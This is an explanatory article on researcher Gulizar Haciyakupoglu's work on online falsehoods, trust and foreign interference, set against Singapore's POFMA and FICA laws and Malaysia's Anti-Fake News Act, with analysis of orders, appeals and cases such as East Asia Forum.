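# Gulizar Haciyakupoglu on Singapore's laws against online falsehoods and foreign interference

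## Who Haciyakupoglu is and what she has written on trust

Gulizar Haciyakupoglu is a communications researcher in Singapore who studies influence operations, online harms, and how people decide what to trust on the internet. An influence operation is an organised effort to shift the opinions or behaviour of a chosen audience, usually by people who hide who they are or whom they work for. Singapore has passed three laws since 2019 on problems she has written about. The Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019 (POFMA) lets ministers order corrections to false statements of fact. The Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act of 2021 (FICA) targets covert foreign involvement in domestic politics. A 2024 amendment to election law bans deepfakes of candidates, which are images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI to imitate them. Much of her work predates these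 laws, and a good part of it is about other countries.

### Career and writings

Haciyakupoglu took her first degree in a joint programme of Boğaziçi University in Istanbul and the State University of New York at Binghamton. According to her RSIS staff page, *Dr Gulizar Haciyakupoglu*, she went on to a master's in political communication at Sheffield and a doctorate in communications and new media at the National University of Singapore. Before that she was a channel sales manager at IBM Turkey, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The staff page lists her as a Research Fellow at the Centre of Excellence for National Security (CENS), and by mid-2026 RSIS listed her as a Senior Associate Fellow there. Her fields include disinformation, trust, online activism and campaigns for gender equality online.

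RSIS, the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, is a graduate school and think tank within Nanyang Technological University. It also runs programmes for senior military and national security officers. CENS has been one of its research units since April 2006, and its stated purpose is to raise "the intellectual capital invested in strategising national security". Haciyakupoglu therefore works in a university unit that exists to produce analysis for policymakers. Working there doesn't make her a government spokeswoman, and her colleagues' views are not evidence of hers.

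These are the writings that bear most directly on the three laws:

- **2018:** a joint RSIS policy report, *Countering Fake News*, in March. An opinion article in *The Diplomat* (April) and a long paper in the journal *Defence Strategic Communications* (autumn), both on Malaysia's election and its politics of "fake news", are hers alone.
- **2019:** an opinion article on Southeast Asia and a book chapter on resilience to disinformation, both hers alone, and a chapter with Benjamin Ang of CENS on China's information operations in the Taiwan Strait.
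- **2020:** two reports on foreign interference, written with CENS colleagues, in March and April; in June, a commentary on pandemic surveillance with Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman.
- **2021:** a chapter with Michael Raska of RSIS on China's political warfare in Taiwan.
- **2024:** an article on deepfakes.

### False news and trust at Gezi

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads in order to deceive, while misinformation is false content that someone passes on without meaning to deceive. The same video can be either, depending on the intent of the person sharing it. In July 2026 the Singaporean broadcaster CNA found about 500 TikTok videos with false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia, which had drawn more than 3 million views (*AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok*, 2026). Someone who made such a video knowing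 it to be false was spreading disinformation, while a viewer who believed it and sent it to her family was spreading misinformation. A law that punishes deceit would have to treat the two differently.

Many of the people in Haciyakupoglu's early work were in that viewer's position. In 2013 a small sit-in against the demolition of Gezi Park in Istanbul grew into protests across Turkey after a harsh police response. Mainstream television and newspapers largely ignored the protests. Protesters turned to Facebook and Twitter for news and practical information, such as where the police were and which places were safe. In *Social Media and Fabricated News during the Gezi Riots*, Haciyakupoglu (2014) cites a poll of 4,411 participants by the Turkish research firm KONDA, in which 69 per cent had heard of the protests through social media and 7 per cent through television.

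She groups the false items by which side they helped. Some stirred up the protesters. People shared a photograph of the 2012 Istanbul Marathon as one of demonstrators crossing the Bosphorus bridge, and a rumour spread that the supreme court would topple the government if protesters held out for 48 hours. Others helped the government. After protesters used a mosque as an infirmary, a picture appeared showing beer cans inside it. Officials said the story was true and promised a video, which by her account they never released. The ruling AKP said over a million people attended one of its rallies, but academics calculated that the site could hold at most half that number.

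Haciyakupoglu argues that protesters passed on false information mostly because of urgency. A warning about the police is useful only if it arrives quickly, and checking it takes time. Fear, anger and the very large volume of messages also led people to forward messages before checking them. But protesters also built a rough system of correction. They reposted false items with a warning attached, asked whoever had shared them to take them down, and contacted people at the scene to find out what had happened. Some appointed themselves editors. She judges that this slowed false news "to a certain degree" but could not stop it, because there were too many messages, users differed widely in skill, and some of the fakes were convincing.

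That judgment rests on Turkish press reports and her own reading of events. She did not measure how widely the corrections spread or how many people changed their minds, so the paper is better evidence of what protesters tried than of how well it worked. She also uses "misinformation", "disinformation" and "fabricated news" almost as synonyms.

*Social Media and Trust during the Gezi Protests in Turkey* (Haciyakupoglu and Zhang, 2015), the journal article that followed, has a narrower question and a firmer method. It examines what role social media played in the protests and, in particular, how protesters built and kept up trust in one another. Haciyakupoglu and her co-author, Weiyu Zhang, interviewed 21 active protesters in depth. They distinguish social trust, which is trust in people, from system trust, which here means trust in the technology that carries the message. Their main finding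 is that protesters did not separate the two in practice.

The link between them is what researchers call affordances, the things that a technology's design allows its users to do, such as looking through a stranger's profile. These features helped protesters identify socially with the person behind a piece of information, and so trust that person. Physical constraints and technological barriers also affected how much protesters trusted the features themselves. Protesters therefore judged both the person and the channel when deciding whether to believe a message.

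Twenty-one interviews are enough to show how such judgments work, but not how common each kind was among the protesters, let alone among Turks who stayed at home. The protesters may also have trusted sources that were wrong. The finding still matters for anyone designing a remedy, because if people believe a message based on who sent it and how it reached them, they will judge a correction the same way, and those who most distrust officials may not believe an official notice. Haciyakupoglu and Zhang did not test that last point, which is an inference from their work.

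### State power and consent in the pandemic

The 2014 paper also examines what a government can do with the traces people leave online. Turkish police detained people over tweets in support of Gezi, and the authorities used the stored messages as evidence. The AKP recruited 6,000 people for its social media work. Haciyakupoglu borrows a phrase from the theorist Gayatri Spivak to call social media both poison and medicine.

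She returned to the problem in June 2020 with "Pandemic, Technology and Privacy: How Far Will the State Go?", an RSIS commentary whose first author was Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman, also of CENS. It is about the contact-tracing apps that governments were then launching to find out who had been near a person infected with COVID-19. Such apps depend directly on public trust. The authors cite an Oxford study that put the necessary uptake at 60 per cent or more, and they name worry about privacy as one reason uptake fell short.

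They compare countries on transparency and user choice. India introduced its app, Aarogya Setu, as voluntary and then made it compulsory for central government employees and some private-sector staff. Its terms left unclear how it tracked and stored location data. European law gave users some protection. They judge Singapore favourably, describing its TraceTogether app as built with transparency and privacy in mind and noting that outsiders could inspect the published source code. They also mention SafeEntry, the compulsory check-in system for places such as shopping malls, and ask how governments might use the combined data after the emergency, for example to forecast crime or manage unrest.

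The authors base their argument on two imagined scenarios. In the first, a government short of money cuts its support to citizens, and some of them turn to petty crime. Fearing that the police will find them through the app, they stop using it, and the virus spreads among them undetected. In the second, people in insecure work have suffered most and resent being watched. They begin to film police officers on duty, a practice known as "sousveillance", or watching from below. The government sees this as a threat and adds more surveillance. In both cases the state loses people's cooperation because it used a tool for something they had not agreed to. The authors conclude that governments should use such technology with empathy and uphold individual rights and privacy.

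The scenarios are thought experiments, so they don't show how often this happens. One of the questions proved relevant, though. In January 2021 Desmond Tan, then Minister of State for Home Affairs, told Singapore's Parliament that the police could obtain TraceTogether data for criminal investigations, and the next month Parliament passed a law restricting that use to serious offences. An auditor can learn from published source code what an app collects, but not who may later demand the data. The commentary's assessment of the Singaporean app was too favourable on this point.

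CENS's pandemic writing contains more than one position. A month earlier, Abdul Rahman (2020) had argued in *COVID-19 and the Acceleration of State Surveillance*, which he wrote alone, that fear of punishment had perhaps done more to make people comply than fear for their privacy and liberties.

### The Select Committee of 2018

Singapore already had a law against online falsehoods by the time of the pandemic, and the case for it came from a parliamentary inquiry. On 10 January 2018, Parliament considered a government discussion paper and a motion to appoint a Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods. The committee was to examine who spreads falsehoods online and why, what harm this could do to Singapore's society and institutions, and what the country should do about it, including through legislation. The ten-member committee, chaired by Deputy Speaker Charles Chong, held public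 hearings on eight days in March.

Parliament of Singapore's *Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods* lists several witnesses from RSIS: Shashi Jayakumar, then head of CENS; his CENS colleagues Jennifer Yang Hui, Benjamin Ang and Norman Vasu; and Michael Raska. Haciyakupoglu is not listed as a witness, and her name is not on any of the published submissions. The committee held two sessions in private, and three numbers are missing from the list of submissions, so a contribution cannot be ruled out entirely, but nothing in the record suggests she made one.

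The committee issued a unanimous report in September after considering 169 written submissions and hearing from 65 individuals and organisations. In the Parliament of Singapore's *Report of the Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods*, it called such falsehoods a real and serious problem for Singapore that put national security, social cohesion and democratic institutions at risk. Its central claim is that falsehoods have an advantage over corrections. The members cited an MIT study in which false stories were 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted than true ones, and a University of Buffalo study in which fewer than 20 per cent of users who had shared or liked a false tweet corrected it after others had debunked it. They added that corrections often never reach the people who saw the original.

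The evidence about Singapore itself is harder to weigh. The committee said that foreign states had carried out information operations against the country, but it heard some of the evidence in private. It also counted cyber-attacks, including the theft of patient data from the healthcare group SingHealth, as a sign of the danger, because it saw hacking and disinformation as part of the same toolkit. Such attacks are a reason for vigilance, but they don't prove that there was a disinformation campaign. The committee was more careful about elections, and said it was unclear from the overall evidence whether falsehoods change votes.

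They made 22 recommendations. Many had nothing to do with new offences: media education, better journalism, a fact-checking coalition, research into social divisions. The legal ones were these:

- powers for the government to get corrections seen, limit exposure to a falsehood and stop bots and advertising from amplifying it, all within hours, on closed platforms as well as open ones, and with safeguards for due process;
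- measures, including legislation, to protect the integrity of elections;
- rules to cut off advertising revenue from those who spread falsehoods and make them give up their profits;
- criminal penalties, but only above a threshold of guilt and harm;
- possible regulation of technology companies.

The committee also asked for a national strategy against state-sponsored disinformation. Six years before the election ban, it was already worried about deepfakes, which it said had become relatively easy and cheap to make.

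Some objected that such laws would harm free speech, and the committee's members replied that falsehoods themselves damage the democratic contest of ideas that free speech is meant to protect. Others said that nobody can define a falsehood, and the members answered that courts do so regularly. That answer is weaker than it seems, because courts decide after hearing both sides, while the committee wanted action within hours, which would probably require someone other than a judge to make the first decision. The members had a better answer to the suggestion that technology companies should deal with the problem voluntarily, because Facebook, Twitter and Google had confirmed that, without a law, they would not generally remove content merely for being false.

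Haciyakupoglu did not draw the comparison herself, but her work on Turkey supports the committee's view that users correcting one another will not be enough. But in her account of Gezi, the officials who vouched for the story about the mosque belonged to the government, and a power to correct falsehoods is only as trustworthy as the people who hold it. The committee did recognise that participation, transparency and accountability affect whether the public trusts public institutions' response to falsehoods, and it told those institutions to communicate early.

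The government accepted the committee's approach in principle on 20 September 2018, one day after receiving the report, according to the Ministry of Law's *Government Accepts In-Principle Select Committee’s Recommendation For Multi-Pronged Response* (2018). POFMA followed the next year.

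## Laws against online falsehoods: POFMA and its Malaysian counterpart

The government introduced its bill on 1 April 2019. Parliament passed it on 8 May after a vigorous debate, according to Quek, Chiam and colleagues' *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act* (2019), and the Act took effect on 2 October. Its long title also covers the misuse of online accounts and the transparency of political advertisements (Singapore Statutes Online, *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019*, 2019), but most of the argument since has been about the ministers' power to order corrections.

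### How an order works

A minister can act if someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore through the internet and the minister thinks an order would be in the public interest. On the public interest, section 10 of the Act, as reproduced by the legal database LawPlayer, requires only that the minister "is of the opinion" that an order is called for. Any minister may do this, including the one whose ministry the statement criticises, even if the author has already amended or deleted the statement. The minister instructs the POFMA Office to issue the order, and no judge takes part at this stage.

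The Act defines its terms broadly. A statement of fact is anything a reasonable person would take as a representation of fact, so opinions are excluded. It counts as false if it is misleading, wholly or in part, on its own or in context. The public interest covers national security, public health, relations with other countries, elections and hostility between groups. It also covers public confidence in how the government does its job, so an article criticising the government can lead to an order if it contains a factual error.

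The POFMA Office's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act* describes corrections as the law's primary tools and reserves the stronger orders for more serious cases. The main ones are these:

| Order | Who receives it | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|
| Correction Direction | Whoever communicated the statement | Publish a notice that it is false; the statement may stay online |
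| Stop Communication Direction | Whoever communicated the statement | Stop communicating it in Singapore |
| Targeted Correction Direction | The platform that carried it | Show a notice to all users in Singapore who access the falsehood |
| Disabling Direction | The platform that carried it | Cut off access for users in Singapore |
| General Correction Direction | Platforms, newspapers, broadcasters or telecoms companies | Carry a correction to the wider public |
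| Account Restriction Direction | The platform hosting a fake account or bot | Close the account or limit what it can do |

In *Fake News and Disinformation*, three of Haciyakupoglu's RSIS colleagues, Jayakumar, Ang and Anwar (2020), describe the targeted correction as unique to the Singaporean law. Such a correction addresses the Select Committee's complaint that corrections seldom reach the people who saw the original falsehood.

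Ignoring a correction order is a crime. An individual faces a fine of up to S$20,000, a year in prison or both, and an organisation a fine of up to S$500,000. The Act also makes it an offence to knowingly communicate a falsehood that is likely to cause one of the listed harms, with a maximum of five years in prison for an individual, or ten if they used a bot or a fake account. The difference between disinformation and misinformation therefore matters for this offence but not for a correction order, which can go to someone who made an honest mistake.

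According to the Singapore government's *Tabulation of POFMA Cases and Actions*, a minister can make a website a "declared online location" once it has carried three different falsehoods that were the subject of POFMA orders, if all three first appeared there within the previous six months. The site must then tell its visitors about the declaration and may not carry paid content in Singapore. If it breaks these rules, the government can have access to it disabled. The tabulation, which runs to mid-2026, records five general corrections, five orders to block access and ten declaration notices, all far less common than ordinary correction directions.

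### Appeals and the burden of proof

Anyone who objects to an order must first ask the minister to vary or cancel it. If the minister refuses, the recipient can appeal to the High Court, but only on the grounds that he didn't communicate the statement, that it is true or isn't a statement of fact, or that complying is technically impossible. The order stays in force in the meantime. In such an appeal, the court does not decide whether the order was in the public interest.

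The Act does not specify who must prove whether a statement is true or false, and in early 2020 two High Court judges disagreed. In a case over the opposition Singapore Democratic Party's claims about job losses among local professionals, the judge held that the minister had to prove the statement false. *Truth or Dare* (2020), a video commentary on POFMA, dates the party's article to 8 June 2019, almost four months before the law took effect. In the other case, the judge put the burden on The Online Citizen, a political news site that had reported a Malaysian rights group's allegations about how officers carried out hangings at Changi Prison.

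In October 2021 the Court of Appeal settled the question in the government's favour, ruling that whoever wants the order set aside must prove that one of the grounds applies. This is harder when the state holds the evidence. The Singapore Democratic Party could at least argue from published labour statistics, but The Online Citizen had to challenge the state's account of what happens in an execution chamber without access to the chamber or records of its own.

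### Malaysia's law and the "fake news" label

RSIS's list of Haciyakupoglu's publications, last updated in November 2023, includes nothing devoted to POFMA. Her most detailed work on a law of this kind is about Malaysia, where Parliament passed the Anti-Fake News Act in April 2018, a month before a general election. The vote was 123 to 64, according to *Anti-Fake News Act* (Beh, 2018).

The Malaysian Act defined fake news as any news, information, data or reports that were "wholly or partly false". The maximum penalty was six years in prison and a fine of RM500,000. Quartz's *Malaysia’s fake news law is going to make it hard to talk* adds that the Act applied to foreigners abroad if their reports concerned Malaysia or a Malaysian citizen. POFMA defines falsity about as broadly, but Singaporean ministers usually respond with a notice, while the Malaysian law relied mainly on criminal punishment.

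Haciyakupoglu (2018), in *Malaysia's Elections and the Anti-Fake News Act*, begins with an example from the statute, in which someone falsely announces that a supermarket owner will hand out gifts. Something similar happened days after the law came into force, when a message that the Crown Prince of Johor would pay for people's groceries spread on social media and hundreds of people turned up. The article sets out to discuss the limits of legal action and the law's possible effect on the election. Beh also cites it for the points that the timing was suspicious and that the authorities had already censored publications reporting on the 1MDB scandal.

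Investigators were looking into claims that hundreds of millions of dollars from 1MDB, a state investment fund, had ended up in the personal account of the prime minister, Najib Razak. In *The ‘Fake News’ Label and Politicisation of Malaysia’s Elections* (2018), her journal article on the election, Haciyakupoglu shows how his government dismissed these claims as "fake news". A deputy minister, Jailani Johari, said that any information about 1MDB that the government had not verified would count as fake. After Najib lost the election, investigators found signs that some of the dismissed claims might have been accurate.

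Her most serious objection to such a law is that officials who can declare a report false can also do so when it is true and damages them, and the public may not find out until those officials have lost power. She also describes how the authorities used the Act days before the vote to investigate Mahathir Mohamad, the opposition's candidate for prime minister, for saying that someone had sabotaged his plane, and Rafizi Ramli, another opposition politician, for social media comments about the filing of nomination papers.

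She doesn't present the opposition as innocent. A story that Bangladeshis in blue caps were arriving to vote illegally hurt the ruling coalition, and she notes that it built on a suspicion Mahathir had helped to create. The opposition also campaigned on a promise to repeal the Act.

Haciyakupoglu lists four ways in which the law failed:

- the authorities convicted one Danish visitor but never concluded their cases against opposition politicians;
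- false messages went on spreading, including one that voters had to wear office attire;
- the law did not silence the opposition and drew new criticism of its own;
- it did not distract voters from the concerns that may have cost the coalition the election.

The first two are about whether the Act worked against falsehoods. The last two rest on the assumption that the Act was partly meant to protect the government. Many critics believed this, but she reports it as an allegation. A month is a short trial for any law, and she says the Act's effect on the result is hard to gauge. She relied on English-language news coverage and existing scholarship because there was too little time to get ethics approval for interviews.

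The one conviction is useful for comparing the two laws, although she doesn't make the comparison. The Dane, Salah Salem Saleh Sulaiman, said in a YouTube video that police had taken 50 minutes to reach the scene of a shooting in Kuala Lumpur. The police said a patrol car got there in eight. He apologised, could not pay the fine and went to prison for a month. Under POFMA a minister could have ordered him to put the police figure next to his own, which would have been much milder and more informative for viewers.

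Repeal took longer than the opposition had promised. After returning to office, Mahathir first spoke of redefining the law instead of abolishing it. The lower house voted to repeal it in August 2018, but the upper house blocked the bill, and the Act remained in force until December 2019. In *Suppressing Fake News or Chilling Free Speech*, Kok observes that the authorities kept pursuing fake news under older laws, particularly the Communications and Multimedia Act. Haciyakupoglu had warned of this in 2018, when she wrote that the new government's commitment to free speech would be tested once it faced criticism, and urged it to look at the other laws that restrict the press.

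### What a law needs around it

She had earlier been less wary of legislation. A month before the Malaysian Act, she and four CENS colleagues, Jennifer Yang Hui, V. S. Suguna, Dymples Leong and Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman, published *Countering Fake News* (2018), a survey of government responses to false news. They treat false news as a national security problem when it undermines social cohesion or public institutions. They say that laws can hold both technology companies and individuals to account and can limit the effect of automated accounts. They also note that people use the term "fake news" to denigrate views they dislike.

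Even so, the authors thought it too early to judge whether such laws worked, and they wanted them combined with other measures. The report recommends that governments prepare for the particular risks of an election or similar event beforehand, and work with industry, civil society and regional bodies. For when a falsehood emerges, it recommends a crisis communications plan and fact-checkers. Over the longer term, it recommends media literacy, better norms about sharing information, and clear responsibilities for technology companies. The Select Committee made recommendations similar to most of these six months later.

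The Malaysian article adds restraint by people in power, a condition that the joint report's summary leaves out. Haciyakupoglu wants guidelines for how politicians and parties communicate, and she wants citizens to hold them to those guidelines. She argues that this only works if people can criticise the government freely and the government does not control the press. She also wants better ways to trace paid online campaigners, known in Malaysia as cyber troops, to whoever directs them. Parties give these groups enough freedom over content that the parties can deny responsibility for the posts, and correcting a post does little about the people behind it.

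In *Southeast Asia's Battle Against Disinformation* (2019), written for The Diplomat two months before the POFMA bill, she argued that no country can contain disinformation alone because it crosses borders. But Southeast Asian governments disagree about what the problem is, and some are accused of causing it. Critics say Myanmar's military used disinformation and hate speech against the Rohingya. The region's governments also lack a common adversary, while many European states share one in Russia. She expected some governments to be careful about free speech and others to turn to surveillance, censorship or even firewalls, and thought both trends had arguably begun. She recommended starting small, with cooperation on single issues, pooled resources and exchanges between non-governmental groups.

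This is a reason not to treat POFMA as a model for the region, since the same power may do much more harm under a different government. The legal scholars Chen, Kok and Sui (2026), in *Singapore*, take a more favourable view, calling the country's approach to regulating social media "targeted and sensible", but they also ask whether it would suit other places.

CENS held a workshop on online falsehoods and influence operations in November 2019, a month after POFMA took effect. Haciyakupoglu was one of nine rapporteurs for the report that RSIS (2020) published the following March. The nineteen speakers discussed topics including trolling in the Philippines and falsehoods in Sri Lanka. The session on remedies covered training for civil servants, a media literacy programme at a Finnish high school and a citizens' initiative in Lithuania. These examples fit well with the non-legal measures in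 the 2018 report, but they came from the speakers, and the summary includes none of Haciyakupoglu's own opinions.

### The order against East Asia Forum

In 2023 the government used POFMA against East Asia Forum, a policy website based at the Australian National University, over an article on a series of political scandals in Singapore. Indranee Rajah, a minister in the Prime Minister's Office, had a correction direction issued requiring the site to post notices at the top of its webpages. East Asia Forum did not post them, and the government blocked the site in Singapore. The author then retracted the article and apologised publicly, and the government withdrew both the direction and the block. Its official list shows three actions cancelled in September 2023.

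The Online Citizen's *Is the withdrawal of access blocking direction of East Asia Forum* objects that the foreign site escaped any penalty for ignoring the order, when a local one might have faced prosecution. It also compares the case with an article in The Economist that questioned the independence of Singapore's anti-corruption agency. The government responded to that article with a letter from its High Commissioner in London and issued no order. The Online Citizen has a stake in the argument, having been under POFMA orders itself, but the government did treat the two cases differently. The lack of a penalty may be partly due to the difficulty of prosecuting a publisher in Australia. That does not explain why the government issued an order over one foreign article and only sent a letter about the other.

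Haciyakupoglu has not written about this case in any of these texts, so what follows applies her analysis of Malaysia to it. She would probably ask first who decided. A member of the government ruled on the truth of an article about scandals involving that government, and no court examined the ruling before the block took effect. She had also warned that restricting information online can favour one version of the truth over others and discourage criticism. An academic in Singapore who watched a colleague apologise in public might well become more careful, although nobody has shown that this happened.

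Her analysis would not show that the article was right. In the 1MDB affair, later investigations gave people reason to believe the claims that officials had dismissed, and nothing comparable has emerged here. The Malaysian authorities opened criminal investigations into opposition leaders days before an election, whereas this case involved no election or criminal charge, and East Asia Forum could have appealed. Still, the outcome fits poorly with the government's description of its own law, which is that a correction leaves the original in place so that readers can compare the two. Readers in Singapore could not open the site while it was blocked, and the article was gone afterwards.

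### The charge of partisan use

Long before 2023, critics had made the larger accusation that POFMA protects the ruling People's Action Party (PAP). *Singapore’s online falsehoods law* (2019), an academic paper from the year the law was passed, accuses the government of using the mainstream media, online trolls and influencers to marginalise the bill's critics, and calls the level of opposition unprecedented. Singh, in *POFMA a Shield Not a Sword*, a speech for the opposition Workers' Party, says the law gives the government of the day too much power to pursue "collateral purposes". He points out that PAP members had justified it with talk of riots and deaths, but ministers could use it on minor misleading comments. His party wanted courts to decide, under procedures as fast as the government demanded.

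Early use of the Act gave the critics some support. The first recipients of orders, at the end of 2019, included an opposition party and several opposition politicians. S. Iswaran, then the minister for communications, told Parliament in January 2020 that this was a coincidence. More broadly, the government argues that a correction leaves the original statement in place, that readers can see both versions and that the courts can overturn an order. As a safeguard, senior civil servants take over the ministers' powers during elections. They answer to those ministers for the rest of the term, so they are not fully independent of them, but Malaysia's law had no similar safeguard.

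The number of orders issued to the opposition cannot show whether ministers apply POFMA neutrally, because opposition politicians make more claims against the government and would probably receive more corrections even from a neutral minister. A better test would be whether ministers also correct falsehoods that help their own side, which would require knowing which false statements they left uncorrected. In Malaysia, for example, officials dismissed claims about 1MDB that may well have been true, and under a law like POFMA the same government would have decided whether to correct its own denials.

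## Foreign interference: the 2020 reports and FICA

POFMA applies only to false statements of fact, and a foreign government can interfere without making any. It could run hundreds of fake accounts that repeat the same opinion, or secretly pay for a newspaper that prints accurate but one-sided news. K. Shanmugam, then minister for both law and home affairs, made this point at an RSIS conference in September 2019. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Bill Annexes A to I*, background papers for the later bill, he said Singapore needed a further law because hostile information campaigns don't depend only on falsehoods. Six months later, Haciyakupoglu and five CENS colleagues published the first of two reports on the subject.

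### Where influence becomes interference

Abdul Rahman, Haciyakupoglu and colleagues (2020), in *Cases of Foreign Interference in Asia*, say that foreign interference occurs when a foreign entity with hostile intent acts deliberately, covertly and deceptively to disrupt another state's politics and policies. The entity need not be a government. The other four authors are Benjamin Ang, Dymples Leong, Jennifer Yang Hui and Teo Yi-Ling.

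Foreign influence also aims to change minds, but it does so openly, and most states tolerate it. The report's examples include public diplomacy, foreign aid, foreign-owned television channels and opinion articles whose authorship is transparent. An ambassador who published an article under his own name in a Singaporean newspaper, arguing for a trade deal, would be exercising influence. If his embassy instead secretly paid a local columnist to present the same argument as her own, intending to disrupt Singapore's politics, that would be interference.

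The tactics they list fall into three groups. A foreign entity can covertly fund or coerce people and institutions, such as politicians, officials, charities, universities and the media. It can mount cyberattacks, including "hack and leak" operations that steal and publish embarrassing material. It can also run a hostile information campaign, often through fake accounts that pose as local people.

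The authors say that the definitions are fluid and that one country may condemn what another accepts. A foreign entity can also build a relationship openly and exploit it later. They mention the Confucius Institutes, Chinese-funded language and culture centres at foreign universities. The institutes don't actively push a party line, but critics accuse them of steering discussion away from sensitive subjects.

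### The cases

The clearest Singaporean case dates from 1964, when Aw Kow, a prominent businessman, took a large loan from senior officials of a Communist intelligence service based in Hong Kong. He used it to set up the Eastern Sun, an English-language daily, and agreed that the paper would follow principles set by the foreign state. Aw admitted this, the editorial staff resigned and the paper closed. The case meets every part of the definition, including a long-term aim of gaining control of the Singaporean press.

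The second case is Huang Jing, a professor at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy whom Singapore expelled in 2017. The Ministry of Home Affairs said he had worked with foreign intelligence operatives, recruited others and tried to influence the government's foreign policy and public opinion on behalf of a country it did not name. The ministry called this "subversion and foreign interference". The report relies on the ministry's statement and press coverage of it, so readers cannot independently check the accusation.

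Other examples fit the definition less well. In 2015 the Chinese ambassador to Malaysia told ethnic Chinese Malaysians in Kuala Lumpur's Chinatown that China would not "sit idly by" if anyone infringed its interests. The remark was inflammatory, and the Chinese government later apologised, but he made it in public and under his own name. Under the report's own framework, public statements by foreign officials are influence that states usually tolerate.

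The report also includes a "curious" spike in anonymous online comments critical of Singapore during a dispute with Malaysia in 2018. Edwin Tong, then a senior minister of state, had told Parliament in February 2019 that about 40 per cent of the comments on one issue, on the social media pages of alternative news outlets, came from accounts with no identifiable face. But according to the Ministry of Home Affairs, he also said that the government did not know who owned the accounts or whether foreign actors were coordinating them. Anonymous Singaporeans may have written many of the comments, so the spike is weak evidence of a foreign campaign.

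### Red lines and countermeasures

The authors conclude that each state should define its red lines for foreigners, so that both foreigners and citizens know what they are. A state that defines interference too broadly can damage its diplomatic relations and trade, and its citizens may come to see its actions as a restriction on free speech, which is itself divisive. A state that is too lax, for example by allowing foreign donations to political parties, gives outsiders room to disrupt its politics. The report also records activists' fears that governments will use foreign interference as a pretext for going after dissent. It doesn't specify where Singapore should draw its own lines.

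The same six authors published *Countermeasures Against Foreign Interference* in April 2020. RSIS's summary sets out five steps for the state under attack, in this order:

1. understand the adversary's objectives;
2. assess the state's own vulnerabilities;
3. set clear goals for the countermeasures;
4. set up a task force for strategic responses;
5. counter specific tactics where necessary.

Blocking an account or a website comes in the last step, and only "where necessary". During the assessment, the authors say, a state must watch for attacks on several fronts at once without mistaking a foreign entity's legitimate activity for interference. A task force that misidentified the adversary at this stage would choose the wrong countermeasures.

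The government introduced the FICA bill on 13 September 2021. Ten days later, to accompany the bill, the Ministry of Home Affairs published *Foreign Interference* (2021), an interview with the head of CENS that listed both reports as further reading. The ministry's annexes to the bill also cite the March report. The ministry evidently found them useful, but the citations don't show that the reports shaped the bill. Ministers had been talking about such a law since early 2019, a year before either report came out.

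### How FICA works

Parliament passed the Act on 4 October 2021, three weeks after its introduction. In March that year, the Second Minister for Home Affairs, Josephine Teo, had told Parliament that cases of cyber-enabled interference in elections worldwide rose from seven in 2011–2015 to 41 in 2016–2020. She also said there had been no signs of foreign interference in Singapore's 2020 election. The government therefore based its argument on past cases and events elsewhere.

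The Act has two main parts, which came into force separately. The powers against hostile information campaigns, which took effect in July 2022, allow the Minister for Home Affairs to issue directions to social media companies, internet providers and people who run websites or pages. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, a direction can require the recipient to hand over information that would help establish whether a campaign is foreign, take down content or disable an account. The minister can also proscribe a website that spreads such a campaign, which makes it an offence to operate, support or have advertising dealings with the site.

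The rules on politically significant persons followed in December 2023. They replaced the Political Donations Act, which barred political associations and election candidates from taking foreign money. Tan explained in *Second Reading of Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Bill* that the old law did not apply to members of Parliament as such and dealt only with money. It did not cover foreign volunteers or formal ties to foreign organisations.

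FICA automatically treats people and organisations directly involved in politics as politically significant. The Registrar of Foreign and Political Disclosures can designate others. According to MustShareNews, a Singaporean news site, a designated person must report political donations of S$10,000 or more, foreign affiliations and migration benefits every year. If the risk increases, the authorities can impose stricter measures. Any Singaporean who belongs to a foreign legislature or foreign political organisation must declare it, and failing to do so is a crime.

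The Act also creates offences for people who covertly and knowingly act against Singapore's public interest online on behalf of a foreign principal, meaning the foreign party behind the activity.

As under POFMA, someone who objects to a direction must first go to the minister, but appeals go to a Reviewing Tribunal instead of the High Court. A sitting Supreme Court judge chairs the tribunal, which can overrule the minister. A specialist tribunal makes some sense when a case depends on secret intelligence, but the public may learn less about the government's evidence than it would from an ordinary trial.

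### The legal tests and the 2020 definition

The 2020 reports came out before FICA existed, so they do not compare their definition of interference with the Act's tests. The tests for most of FICA's powers require much less than the six authors' definition does. The table uses the ministry's descriptions of the tests.

| Part of the 2020 definition | Directions against online campaigns | Designation as politically significant | Criminal offences |
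|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign actor | Yes: someone must act as, or for, a foreign principal | No | Yes |
| Hostile intent | No | No | Partly: the person must knowingly act against the public interest |
| Covertness or deception | No | No | Yes: the conduct must be covert |

The minister can issue a direction only if there is online activity by or on behalf of a foreign principal, material is published in Singapore as a result, and he judges a direction to be in the public interest. He can restrict accounts and order technical information even if he only suspects that someone is planning such activity, as long as publication in Singapore is likely. An official can designate a person only if the person's activities are "directed towards a political end" and the official considers countermeasures to be in the public interest. The public interest test is easy to meet because the bill requires only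 that an action be "necessary or expedient".

There is a reasonable argument for these looser tests, since hostile intent is hard to prove and a government that had to prove it first might not be able to act until a campaign had taken effect. Disclosure rules are also meant to find hidden links, so requiring proof of a link first would defeat their purpose. But the 2020 report called for red lines that people could see beforehand. Unlike a ban on foreign donations, a minister's opinion about the public interest isn't such a line, because someone planning a post or an event can't know what the minister will think of it. When members of Parliament asked in 2019 how the government decided who was at risk of foreign influence, the minister replied that there were no specific criteria and that it depended on what people did.

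### What the critics feared

The ministry's annexes quote several objections from unnamed commentators. The main one is that the bill defines foreign interference so broadly that it covers ordinary attempts by Singaporeans to change the law, even when no foreign government is involved. One commentator wrote that openly working with a private foreign citizen to improve public policy would count as foreign interference.

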